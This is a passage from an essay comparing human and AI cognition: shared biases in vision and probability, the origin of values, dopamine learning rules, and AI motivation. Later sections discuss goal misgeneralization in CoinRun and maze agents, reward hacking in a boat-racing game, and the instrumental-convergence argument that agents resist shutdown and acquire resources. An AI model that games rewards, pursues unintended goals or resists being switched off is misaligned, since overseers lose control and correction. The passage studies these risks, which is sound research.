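The differences in the top row are too small to distinguish from zero. Nearly all of the growth came from better recognition of upright White faces, while recognition of upside-down faces stayed poor. Studies of children show a similar pattern for inversion. Experience also matters for the other-race effect in people. Guy and colleagues cite two studies of people of Asian descent whom European parents had adopted early in life. In one study, the adoptees recognised White faces better than Asian ones, and in the other they recognised both equally well.

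Calling these biases optimal isn't quite right, because training only on upright faces neither rewards nor penalises good performance on inverted ones. A network that turned every face upright before identifying it would score equally well in training and have no inversion effect. The networks didn't learn to do this, so the explanation also needs a learning process that generalises poorly from upright faces to inverted ones. Brains and these networks both appear to have such a process, although the networks learn by backpropagation from pictures labelled with names and brains probably don't.

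A prediction about a new system should therefore start with its training data. Guy and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Akbari and Dobs in which training on both Asian and White faces greatly reduced the other-race effect. They also warn that their networks show only that experience is enough to produce the effects in an artificial system. In people, innate tendencies and social motives may also contribute.

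### Orientation and gradual learning

People notice small changes in tilt more easily near vertical and horizontal than near the diagonals. *The tilt illusion arises from an efficient reallocation of neural coding resources* gives the usual explanation that a visual system with limited resources should devote more of them to common orientations. On that account, a network with plenty of resources shouldn't need the bias.

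In *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed striped patches at different angles to three networks trained to classify photographs, and measured how much each layer's activity changed when the angle changed slightly. All three networks were most sensitive near vertical and horizontal. A shortage of capacity is an unlikely cause, because the networks add no noise when they process an image and their inner layers have more units than the image has pixels.

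Their explanation is that networks learn gradually and learn common features first. They demonstrated this with a very simple network that only has to reproduce its input:

output = W × input

The perfect table of weights, W, passes every pattern through unchanged, so it is equally sensitive to all of them and has no bias. Suppose, with invented rates, that each training step closes 10% of the remaining gap for a common pattern and 1% for a rare one. After 20 steps, the network reproduces 88% of the common pattern and 18% of the rare one. After 500 steps, it reproduces over 99% of both, so the bias exists only because training stops early.

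In another experiment, Benjamin and colleagues trained a network to name the orientation of stripes. They added more errors to the labels of common orientations so that the data held equal information about every orientation, but the network still became more sensitive to the common ones.

If gradual learning also causes the orientation bias in people, the bias is procedural, and the shared procedure is very general. Almost any system that learns bit by bit from similar scenes should have the bias, whether or not it uses backpropagation. If limited neurons cause the bias in people, brains and networks have it for different reasons. More training should then shrink the bias in a network, but more experience would leave it in place in a person. Benjamin and colleagues think both causes may operate in people, with gradual learning contributing less with age.

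They also found a third cause through their controls. When they rotated all the training photographs by 45 degrees, the networks became more sensitive to diagonals, as expected, but kept some of their extra sensitivity to vertical and horizontal. They traced at least part of this to the design of some networks, which combine neighbouring pixels on a rectangular grid. A retina has no such grid, so part of the match between people and networks was a coincidence, which they discovered only by changing the training data. The result for hue was cleaner, because the network's sensitivity to hue shifted accordingly when they shifted every colour in the training images.

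### Errors that suggest a shared procedure

Some errors are better evidence about procedure. Ku and colleagues describe experiments in which vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, swapped features between the objects they were describing, as people sometimes do when they remember coloured shapes. The swaps were more common when the objects shared more features, which suggests parallel processing here too. The models also counted a handful of objects accurately but did worse with more, as people do when they have only a glance. The models are unlikely to have picked up this combination of failures from text, so it is fairly good evidence of a similar processing limit, though not of the same procedure in detail.

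The human-like probability judgements of GPT-4 are harder to interpret. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked four language models about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. They combined the answers into sums that the rules of probability require to be zero, including these two:

Z₁ = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

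Z₃ = P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

People's answers give a Z₁ close to zero on average but a Z₃ above zero. In general, their sums are further from zero the more the plus signs outnumber the minus signs. All four models showed the same pattern, though the larger models in each family deviated less.

Psychologists have two main explanations for the human pattern. In the Bayesian Sampler, a person imagines N cases, counts how many include the event, and then combines the count with a prior, which works like adding β imaginary cases of each outcome. If θ is the person's underlying probability for the event, the average judgement is

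(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

With 8 imagined cases and a β of 1, this comes to 0.8θ + 0.1. In the rival explanation, which Fintan Costello and Paul Watts proposed, there is no prior, but the person misreads each imagined case with probability d. The average judgement is then

(1 − 2d)θ + d

When d is 0.1, this is also 0.8θ + 0.1. Suppose the underlying probabilities in Z₃ are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, which obey the rules because 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0. Under either explanation, the judgements are 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50, so Z₃ is 0.10.

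In the Bayesian Sampler, a person draws only a few cases, and pulling judgements towards the middle is the best use of that small sample. In the other explanation, the same bias comes from errors in reading the sample, which could have a physical cause. To predict whether a larger or less noisy system will share the bias, we need to know which explanation is right, and we can't work that out from these averages.

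Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that the models' answers don't separate the two explanations either. They favour the Bayesian Sampler because next-word prediction can, on some assumptions, be rewritten as inference about a hidden probability, though they concede that one of those assumptions may not strictly hold for tokens. They also point out that answering 0.5 to every question would produce the same kind of deviations. To check whether the models were doing this, they asked each question several times. The answers varied most in the middle of the scale and least near 0 and 1, as people's do. That rules out a constant answer, but almost any process that counts a few random cases would produce the same pattern, with or without a prior.

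### How human-like errors changed between model generations

If human-like errors followed from the problem that language models solve, they should be fairly stable as long as the problem stays the same. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, found that they were not. They gave 455 people and ten OpenAI models puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days. The tempting answer to when the cave was half full is 30 days, but the right answer is 59. Hagendorff and colleagues wrote 150 new puzzles of this sort to reduce the risk that the models had memorised the answers.

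| | Tempting wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 55% | 38% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 80% | 5% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 15% | 59% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 0% | 96% |

The smallest and oldest models mostly gave answers that were neither tempting nor right, such as "a lot". So the human-like error appeared as the models became more capable, exceeded the human rate, and then disappeared within one model generation. The same happened with trick questions, such as how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark (the Ark was Noah's). GPT-3 gave the tempting answer to 72% of these, while ChatGPT-4 answered 88% correctly.

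All of these models began by learning to predict text, although the ChatGPT models had further training as well, so the shared starting objective didn't determine whether a model made the error. The newer models usually worked through the puzzles step by step. This also helped GPT-3, whose tempting answers fell from 80% to 29% when it was told to use algebra. But ChatGPT-4 still got 88% right when Hagendorff and colleagues made it answer without any working. They suspect that its training data included many similar problems. Seeing similar problems did help GPT-3, which went from solving none of one type of puzzle to solving 78% after 30 worked examples.

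### Reasoning models

Later models reason at length before answering, but results so far are mixed on whether this removes the remaining biases. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) reviews several studies of anchoring. Two from 2025 found less anchoring in reasoning models, one of them in price negotiations. A 2026 study by Lou and Sun found that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models even when they reasoned step by step or were told to ignore the anchor number.

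Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested six biases with 30 short decision scenarios, giving seven models from four families between 0 and 8,192 tokens of reasoning. Only anchoring went in the human direction, with a large effect of 1.89 standard deviations. Four of the other biases leaned the opposite way in all seven models. With five scenarios for each bias, the reversal was statistically reliable only for framing, the tendency to choose differently when the same outcomes are presented as gains or as losses. Kraishan concludes that extra reasoning doesn't guarantee rationality.

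A model with a reversed bias still makes an error, but it is the opposite of the one human psychology would predict. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* sensibly records whether each answer is correct and, separately, whether it is human-like. A study that only counts errors could report "bias" in a model that never makes the mistakes people make.

Anchoring in these models might not be the human kind either. If it came from adjusting too little, more reasoning should usually reduce it. The models might instead treat the number as a hint, which makes sense if people mostly mention relevant numbers, and would make the bias closer to optimal. The design in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation* can help distinguish these explanations because it presents identical numbers as coming from either a reliable source or a random generator. A system that treats numbers as hints should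 largely ignore the random one, while a system that starts from any given number and adjusts too little should be influenced by both.

The best recent models make far fewer human-like errors in probability judgements. People often judge that two things are more likely together than one is alone, which is impossible. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation* cites a 2026 study in which 58.5% of human judgements contained this error, compared with 18.8% of GPT-5's.

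*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) ran a related test on seven models. Each model gave the probability of a claim directly. In separate conversations, it gave the probabilities needed to calculate that answer, such as how likely the claim's source was to be careful, and how likely the claim was if the source was careful or not. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct and calculated answers differed by less than 2 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a gap equivalent to about 9 points for probabilities near 50%. On average, Haiku and DeepSeek V4-Pro gave direct answers that were higher than the calculated ones, while Gemini 3.8 Flash gave lower ones. The two most coherent models also used far less reasoning than most of the others.

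Potash tested a different rule from the ones Zhu and Griffiths tested, so this doesn't show that the old pattern has gone. But the remaining errors point in opposite directions, which would be odd if training on text made every model distort probabilities in a human-like way.

### Convergence or copying

A language model that shares a human bias may have learned it from people. *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction* mentions two routes, the text that models train on and the judgements of human annotators. If a system's objective is to predict human text, the ideal solution includes reproducing common human errors. The model then gives the same wrong answer as a person while solving a different problem well. McCoy and colleagues' finding that models lean towards probable text is consistent with this explanation.

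This is why the results on faces and orientation are better evidence of convergence than most results on language models. People took the photographs and supplied the labels, but the training data didn't record people's difficulty with upside-down faces. Language models don't automatically copy human biases either. Ku and colleagues report that when models had to predict how people choose between gambles, they predicted much more rational choices than people make.

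Researchers could separate the two explanations for anchoring by training two otherwise identical models, one on ordinary text and one on text edited so that estimates no longer depend on irrelevant numbers mentioned earlier. If only the first model shows anchoring, it probably copied the bias from its training text. If both show it to a similar degree, the bias comes from something about the task or how the models process it, and researchers could vary the source of the number and the amount of reasoning to find out which.

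## Which level an inference about motivations needs

A motivation is what a system is disposed to bring about, which is different from what it can represent or predict. For example, a burglar may know which heirloom a family treasures and use that knowledge to steal it.

"AI systems will have human motivations" can mean several things. It may be a claim at Marr's algorithmic level, that an AI system represents what people value, such as fairness or revenge, and can use this to predict what someone will do next. It may mean that the system acquires goals by a procedure similar to people's, such as revising its expectations after each reward. This is also an algorithmic claim, but about the learning process rather than the finished system. Or it may mean that the system pursues the same things as people, which is a claim at the computational level because it concerns what the system's behaviour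 is for.

Two minds can learn their goals in the same way, and represent the same goals, without pursuing the same ones. Two sisters may both learn what is worth doing from their parents' praise, but if one was praised for sharing and the other for winning, they may want different things, even though each knows what the other wants. The argument from convergence depends on AI systems pursuing the same goals as humans, but nearly all the evidence for it is about what these systems represent.

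### Cannell's argument

*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (Cannell, 2015) gives the fullest argument, in four steps, for expecting AI minds to resemble ours.

1. A brain starts out with a general learning algorithm, a rough layout, some reward machinery and a few simple innate circuits. It learns nearly everything else.
2. What a mind becomes therefore depends mostly on the data it learns from.
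3. AI developers also use general learning algorithms, and will train them on much the same data.
4. So advanced AI could, by default, end up with a range of minds similar to the human range.

Cannell has good evidence that step 1 holds for the cortex. In 2000, Sharma and colleagues rerouted the signals from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. That part of the cortex developed the edge filters typical of visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though not quite as well as usual. Some blind people who navigate by echoes process them largely in what would otherwise be visual cortex. A reader of the essay objected that damage to particular regions can cause lasting, specific disabilities such as face blindness, and that many newborn mammals behave in complex ways from birth. Cannell replied that the rewiring evidence is decisive, at least for the cortex.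 That limit matters because motivations may start outside the cortex.

Step 2 is the weakest step in an inference about motivations. Cannell defines a universal learning machine by its learning algorithm, its starting assumptions and an initial utility function, which scores outcomes. Two such machines could have the same algorithm and data but different utility functions. He writes that a universal learner trained on Atari games becomes "a little gamer agent", but it learns to play well because its designers reward it for points. If they reversed the sign of the reward, the same algorithm would learn to minimize its score on the same games.

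Step 3 is true of some AI systems but not others. Cannell claims that a learner trained on the real world in something like a human body would get something like a human mind. A chatbot is trained on human writing but has no body, which would be a large difference in constraints under the Umwelt hypothesis.

Cannell concedes most of this, including that reward circuitry is innate. Infants, for example, are born with simple taste preferences, which experience refines so that some later come to enjoy coffee. He also writes that AI developers will still need to solve the problem of teaching values. In a later exchange he added that agents with identical world models but different reward functions might kill each other. His argument supports shared concepts and perhaps shared ways of reasoning. He bases his hope for shared values more on copying, because language models train on human thought,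 which includes value judgements.

### Values built out of concepts

Viteri (2023), in *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, thinks this separates values from concepts too neatly. A system that wanted paperclips would need a concept of a paperclip to aim at, so values are built out of concepts. Accurate image classifiers tend to form the same concepts, such as curve detectors, presumably because those concepts work. Viteri asks why systems wouldn't also come to aim at the same concepts, for the same reason.

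One answer is that prediction errors correct a network's concepts in a way they don't correct its goals. If a network confuses cats with foxes, it makes wrong predictions, and training changes it. But a network could understand cats perfectly, be disposed to get rid of them, and still make no wrong predictions.

Viteri sees cooperation as another source of pressure. If octopuses had invented the designs behind today's AI, they would first have needed computers, chip factories and a global economy, and so would have had to cooperate on an enormous scale. He expects that they would have reasonably human values by then. This is the right kind of argument, because it goes from similar demands to similar values without relying on matching features. But he admits that it is missing a step, because a civilisation devoted to paperclips might also coordinate very well. Some ants cooperate in colonies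 of millions without anything much like human ethics. Viteri also expects the pressure to come too late to protect people, because an AI could destroy them well before it needed to get on with them.

Shared concepts make human values available to a system as goals, but the system can represent those values in great detail without pursuing them. To predict the next line of a novel about a miser and his generous niece, for example, a language model has to keep track of what each character wants, and it can't be pursuing both goals.

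The representation may still be useful. If a network already has a concept of fairness, training only has to connect the network's behaviour to it, which is probably easier than building the concept and the connection together. People who want to give AI human values therefore have reason to welcome representations that match human ones, but they still have to connect those representations to behaviour.

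### Where human drives come from

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, accepts much of Cannell's picture. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), he says it is plausible that there is only one practical kind of learning algorithm for general intelligence, and that AI researchers will end up with something like the brain's. But he distinguishes the algorithm from the trained model it produces. He argues that a human-like learning algorithm with 1,000 different reward functions could produce 1,000 models with wildly different desires. Developers can also reward an AI for things that no animal's brain rewards.

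Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, and a steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering subsystem is mostly innate and supplies the rewards. In the new version of his *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, he argues that all human desires, even for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from this innate reward function.

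That raises a difficulty, because nobody is born with circuits for recognising justice. An essay in the magazine Asterisk explains Byrnes's solution with the example of laughter. An innate circuit might trigger laughter in response to mild signs of danger without a serious threat, as when a parent tickles a baby. Other circuits, which Byrnes calls Thought Assessors, learn to predict such reactions from activity in the learning subsystem. As a child's concepts become more abstract, the assessor for laughter starts to respond to jokes and awkward silences. On this account, Viteri is right that values are built from learned concepts, but innate reactions determine which concepts become values.

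The preprint *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain (2026)* offers some biological support. Recent maps of the mouse brain found the greatest variety of neuron types in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, while the cortex mostly repeats a small set. The preprint interprets this as a sign that evolution built many specific drives into the steering subsystem. It credits Byrnes with the idea, so its interpretation isn't independent of him, and many of the cell types may control reflexes such as swallowing, not reward. It also cites better evidence from experiments in which researchers produced thirst, itch, nausea and something like loneliness by stimulating specific groups of cells in rodents. The Asterisk essay is sympathetic to Byrnes but describes his theory as "far from validated in its details".

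Cannell thinks the innate part is simpler. In his view, a child is driven mainly by curiosity and empowerment, which roughly means having many options in the future. He thinks children seek status because they learn that much of what happens to them depends on other people's beliefs and moods, whereas Byrnes thinks the desire for status is innate. But Cannell also found it reasonable that a full description of the human reward function would take thousands of lines of code, so the two disagree less than this suggests.

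If Cannell is right, an AI rewarded for curiosity and control could develop more human-like ambitions than Byrnes would expect. But Cannell also thinks that most of the remaining innate complexity is split between sexual attraction and the social instincts that support altruism. So even on this simpler account, a general learner would need additional innate instincts to develop altruism, which is probably the human motivation people would most like AI to share.

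### Dopamine and temporal-difference learning

Dopamine makes a good test of how much a shared learning procedure tells us about goals, because it is the best-known case of a match between the way brains and AI systems learn from reward. Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons in the midbrain release widely across the brain. Temporal-difference (TD) learning is a method by which a program learns to predict future reward. It keeps an estimate, V, of how much reward to expect from each situation, and at every step it calculates an error:

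δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward received at this step, V(now) is the estimate for the present situation and V(next) is the estimate for the one that follows. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The error δ is positive when things turn out better than expected and negative when they turn out worse. The program then corrects its estimate by a fraction of the error, called the learning rate, α:

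new V(now) = V(now) + αδ

Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times and a drop of juice worth 1 always follows it. To keep the numbers simple, let γ be 1.

| Event | Error before learning | Error after learning |
|---|---|---|
| The light comes on | 0 | +1 |
| The juice arrives | +1 | 0 |
| The juice fails to arrive | 0 | −1 |

After learning, the light has a value of 1, so its appearance is better than expected. The juice is then exactly as expected, since 1 − 1 = 0.

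In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave in this way. At first the neurons fired when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned what the light meant, the neurons fired at the light and no longer at the juice. If the experimenters withheld the juice, firing dropped at the moment the juice was due.

The match between TD learning and dopamine neurons is only partly convergence. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces TD learning back to experiments in which psychologists found that animals learn from prediction errors. Those experiments inspired mathematical models of learning, which informed the algorithms. Byrnes lists TD learning among the ideas that AI researchers "arguably" reinvented after evolution had put them in the brain. That qualifier seems right, because TD learning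 drew partly on animal research before it was found to match the neurons.

Distributional coding is a cleaner case. AI researchers had found that programs often play games better if they learn the whole range of rewards that may follow rather than just the average. One way is to use many estimates, some of which adjust more for good surprises and others more for bad ones. Suppose a reward is either 0 or 10, with equal probability. An estimate that adjusts equally in both directions settles around 5. One that adjusts three times as much for good surprises settles around 7.5, where good surprises of 2.5, counted three times, balance bad ones of 7.5. One with the opposite bias settles around 2.5. A reward of 6 gives a positive error for two of these estimates and a negative error for the other.

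Will Dabney and colleagues looked for this pattern in recordings from mice and reported it in 2020. Different dopamine neurons switched from reduced to increased firing at different sizes of reward, as would be expected if each neuron carried a different prediction. Here the machine version came before the comparison with the brain. If Dabney and colleagues are right, some AI agents and some animals share a learning procedure, which is a more detailed similarity than research on edge filters or grid cells has established.

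### One procedure, opposite preferences

Imagine two learners that both use the TD rule with a learning rate of 0.1. They encounter the same outcome, represent it in the same way and start with a value of 0 for it. Only their reward functions differ: the outcome gives the first learner +1 and the second −1. Each trial ends with the outcome, so there is no next situation to estimate, and the rule reduces to

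new V = V + 0.1 × (r − V)

After n trials the value is r × (1 − 0.9ⁿ).

| Trials | Learner rewarded +1 | Learner rewarded −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| 5 | +0.41 | −0.41 |
| 10 | +0.65 | −0.65 |
| 20 | +0.88 | −0.88 |

If each learner can then choose between this outcome and nothing, which has a value of 0, the first will seek the outcome and the second will avoid it. Their errors are the same size on every trial, and their learning curves are mirror images. Someone who knew only the rule, the learning rate and how the learners represent the outcome could not tell which learner would seek it.

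Mice and cats provide a milder example. Both have dopamine neurons, but mice will work for sugar water, while cats are mostly indifferent to sugar because they lack a working receptor for sweetness. To predict what a cat wants, we would have to add facts about cats to a theory of dopamine.

### The dispute over what dopamine does

Whether the brain uses TD learning at all is now less certain than it was in 2020. In 2022, Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues argued that dopamine helps animals learn what causes rewards by looking backwards. In TD learning, an animal learns how often reward follows a cue. In their model, called ANCCR, it learns how often the cue came before the reward, then converts one into the other by Bayes' rule:

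P(reward | cue) = P(cue | reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

If a tone comes before every reward, but there are ten tones for each reward, the chance of reward after a tone is 1 × 1/10, or 10%. Among other results, Jeong and colleagues reported that the dopamine response to sugar water given at random times grew as mice got more of it. On the standard account, the response should have stayed level or shrunk.

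In more recent experiments, the same laboratory varied the time between rewards. According to a news report by Clarence Oxford (2026), *Brain learns faster from rare rewards than from repetition*, some mice heard a tone and got sugar water every 30 to 60 seconds, while others waited five to ten minutes or longer. Both groups learned the same amount in the same total time, although the mice with short waits had about twenty times as many trials. With a fixed learning rate of 0.1, TD learning would give a value of 0.88 after twenty trials and only 0.10 after one. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* argues that the backward-looking model predicts this scaling, because both parts of the Bayes calculation have to cover the same stretch of past experience. A supporter of TD learning could let the learning rate depend on the spacing, but would then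 have to explain why it does.

The two sides also disagree about what happens when extra rewards make a cue less informative. Qian and colleagues found that unannounced extra rewards weakened an animal's response to the cue more than extra rewards announced by a different cue. They took this as evidence that animals learn forwards, from cue to reward. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* calls this conclusion premature. If animals treat the two cues as partly equivalent, a familiar kind of cue still precedes the announced rewards, so a backward-looking learner would show the same pattern. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, which uses the TD framework, reports that anticipatory responses in this sort of experiment followed the dopamine signal rather than the learned value. If so, dopamine may affect an animal's current behavior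 as well as its learning.

Other findings don't fit the original account well either. Infobae's *Dopamina bajo la lupa* (2026) describes studies in which dopamine neurons responded to novelty, threats and movement. Dopamine also often climbs gradually as an animal approaches a reward it expects, though under the original account a fully predicted reward should produce no error. Defenders can explain some of this. In a model described in Gazeta.ru's *Ученые разгадали одну из давних загадок человеческого мозга* (2026), a fast system that maps the surroundings registers that the reward is near before a slower system does, and the growing gap between them produces the climb. The neuroscientist David Redish, quoted in Exame's *Novas descobertas desafiam 'teoria do prazer' no cérebro* (2026), thinks the new data show more complexity but don't completely invalidate the old model. That seems fair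 as of 2026. Some signal like a prediction error probably exists, but it may be only part of what dopamine neurons do, and the rule that produces it is still unsettled.

The dispute over the learning rule matters a good deal for the claim that AI systems and people acquire goals by the same procedure, but very little for the claim that they pursue the same things. In *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, the backward-looking search begins when an animal receives "a meaningful event (e.g. reward)", so something other than the search has to make sugar water meaningful to a mouse. Whichever rule is correct, it will need a separate account of what counts as a reward.

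### Agents that learned a goal nobody intended

Even the reward function doesn't determine what a trained system pursues. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps through obstacles and is rewarded for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the game level, and the agent became good at reaching it. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still skilfully made its way to the right-hand end, often passing the coin without taking it.

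"Get the coin" and "get to the end" had earned the same reward in every training level, so the score couldn't show which goal the agent had learned. In the new levels, the agent kept its abilities but didn't pursue the goal its designers intended. Placing the coin at random in even a small share of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it, which confirms that the original training hadn't determined which of the two goals the agent would learn.

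In CoinRun, the agent learned to seek something other than what it was rewarded for, even though the designers had chosen the right reward. A badly chosen reward causes a different failure. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* retells the case of an agent in a boat-racing game that scored more by circling to collect power-ups than by finishing the race. That agent learned to seek what it was rewarded for, but the designers had rewarded the wrong thing.

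Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind described further cases later in 2022. In one, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, and it trained alongside an expert that knew the order. Following the expert worked perfectly. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that partner too and lost reward.

Langosco and colleagues had also trained agents to find cheese in a maze, with the cheese always in or near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agents often went to the corner anyway. In 2023, Ulisse Mini and colleagues examined one such network and found eleven channels (sets of units that apply the same filter across the image) that tracked where the cheese was. By altering the activity in these channels, they could partly steer the agent to a place they chose. The network's representation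 of the cheese therefore had some influence on where the agent went, yet in many mazes the agent still went to the corner, which is direct evidence that a system can represent a thing without pursuing it.

These are small agents in simple games, so the results can't be used to estimate how often large systems learn unintended goals. They do show that when two goals lead to the same behavior throughout training, identifying which one a system pursues requires a test in which they lead to different behavior, such as moving the coin. To find out whether an AI system values honesty or only the approval that honesty usually brings, researchers would need situations in which a lie would win approval and the system has no sign that anyone is checking.

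### Why most goals favour acquiring resources

One well-known argument about AI motivation, made by Steve Omohundro in 2008 and developed by Nick Bostrom in 2012, does not depend on AI systems resembling brains. The argument is that almost any goal gives a capable agent reasons to keep itself running, protect its goals from change and acquire resources. These are called instrumental goals because the agent pursues them as means to something else. A system that wants to cure a disease and one that wants to make paperclips can both use more money and computing power, and neither will succeed if someone switches it off.

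A small example shows why the argument works. An agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to one room, and the right path leads to a hall with doors to three more. The agent will enter one of the four rooms and stay there. If we assign each room a random value, independently of the others, the best room is equally likely to be any of the four, so three times out of four the agent does best by going right. This doesn't depend on how the agent represents the rooms, how it learned their values or what it is made of. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more generally that, in a broad class of idealised environments, the best policy for most reward functions tends to keep options open.

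This is a computational-level argument in Marr's sense, since it explains what solves a problem and why. It is also a convergence argument, and a better one for its purpose than any based on edge filters or grid cells, because its premises are about the demands on an agent with goals and its conclusion is about what such an agent would do.

The argument, by design, doesn't specify what the agent ultimately wants. It applies only to systems that choose actions for their effects on the future, and we have to check whether a given AI system does so. The step from "most goals" to "probably this AI's goal" also assumes that training picks goals in something like the way we assigned values to the rooms. If developers had trained the agent specifically to prefer the room on the left, we would learn nothing about its goal by counting the doors on the right. The argument also leaves open how far an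 agent will go to get resources. More resources may not be worth the effort of getting them, and trading for them may work better than taking them.

Cannell's appeal to empowerment has a related limit. He may be right that people and AI systems will both seek to keep their options open, since that helps with most long-term goals. But each would seek options for itself, and two agents that both want control of the same power station are rivals because their motivations are alike. Cannell recognises this and writes that the real question is whether an AI optimises for its own empowerment or for ours.

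Similar behaviour can also come from different motivations. Byrnes writes that he likes money because he has learned that it gets him other things he likes, but that people's fear of heights is innate, even though it also tends to preserve their options. An AI controlling a robot might avoid cliff edges because a fall would end its task. The robot and a person would usually keep the same distance from the edge. But on the glass floor of an observation tower, the person may still feel afraid despite knowing that the floor is safe, while the robot would have no reason to hesitate.
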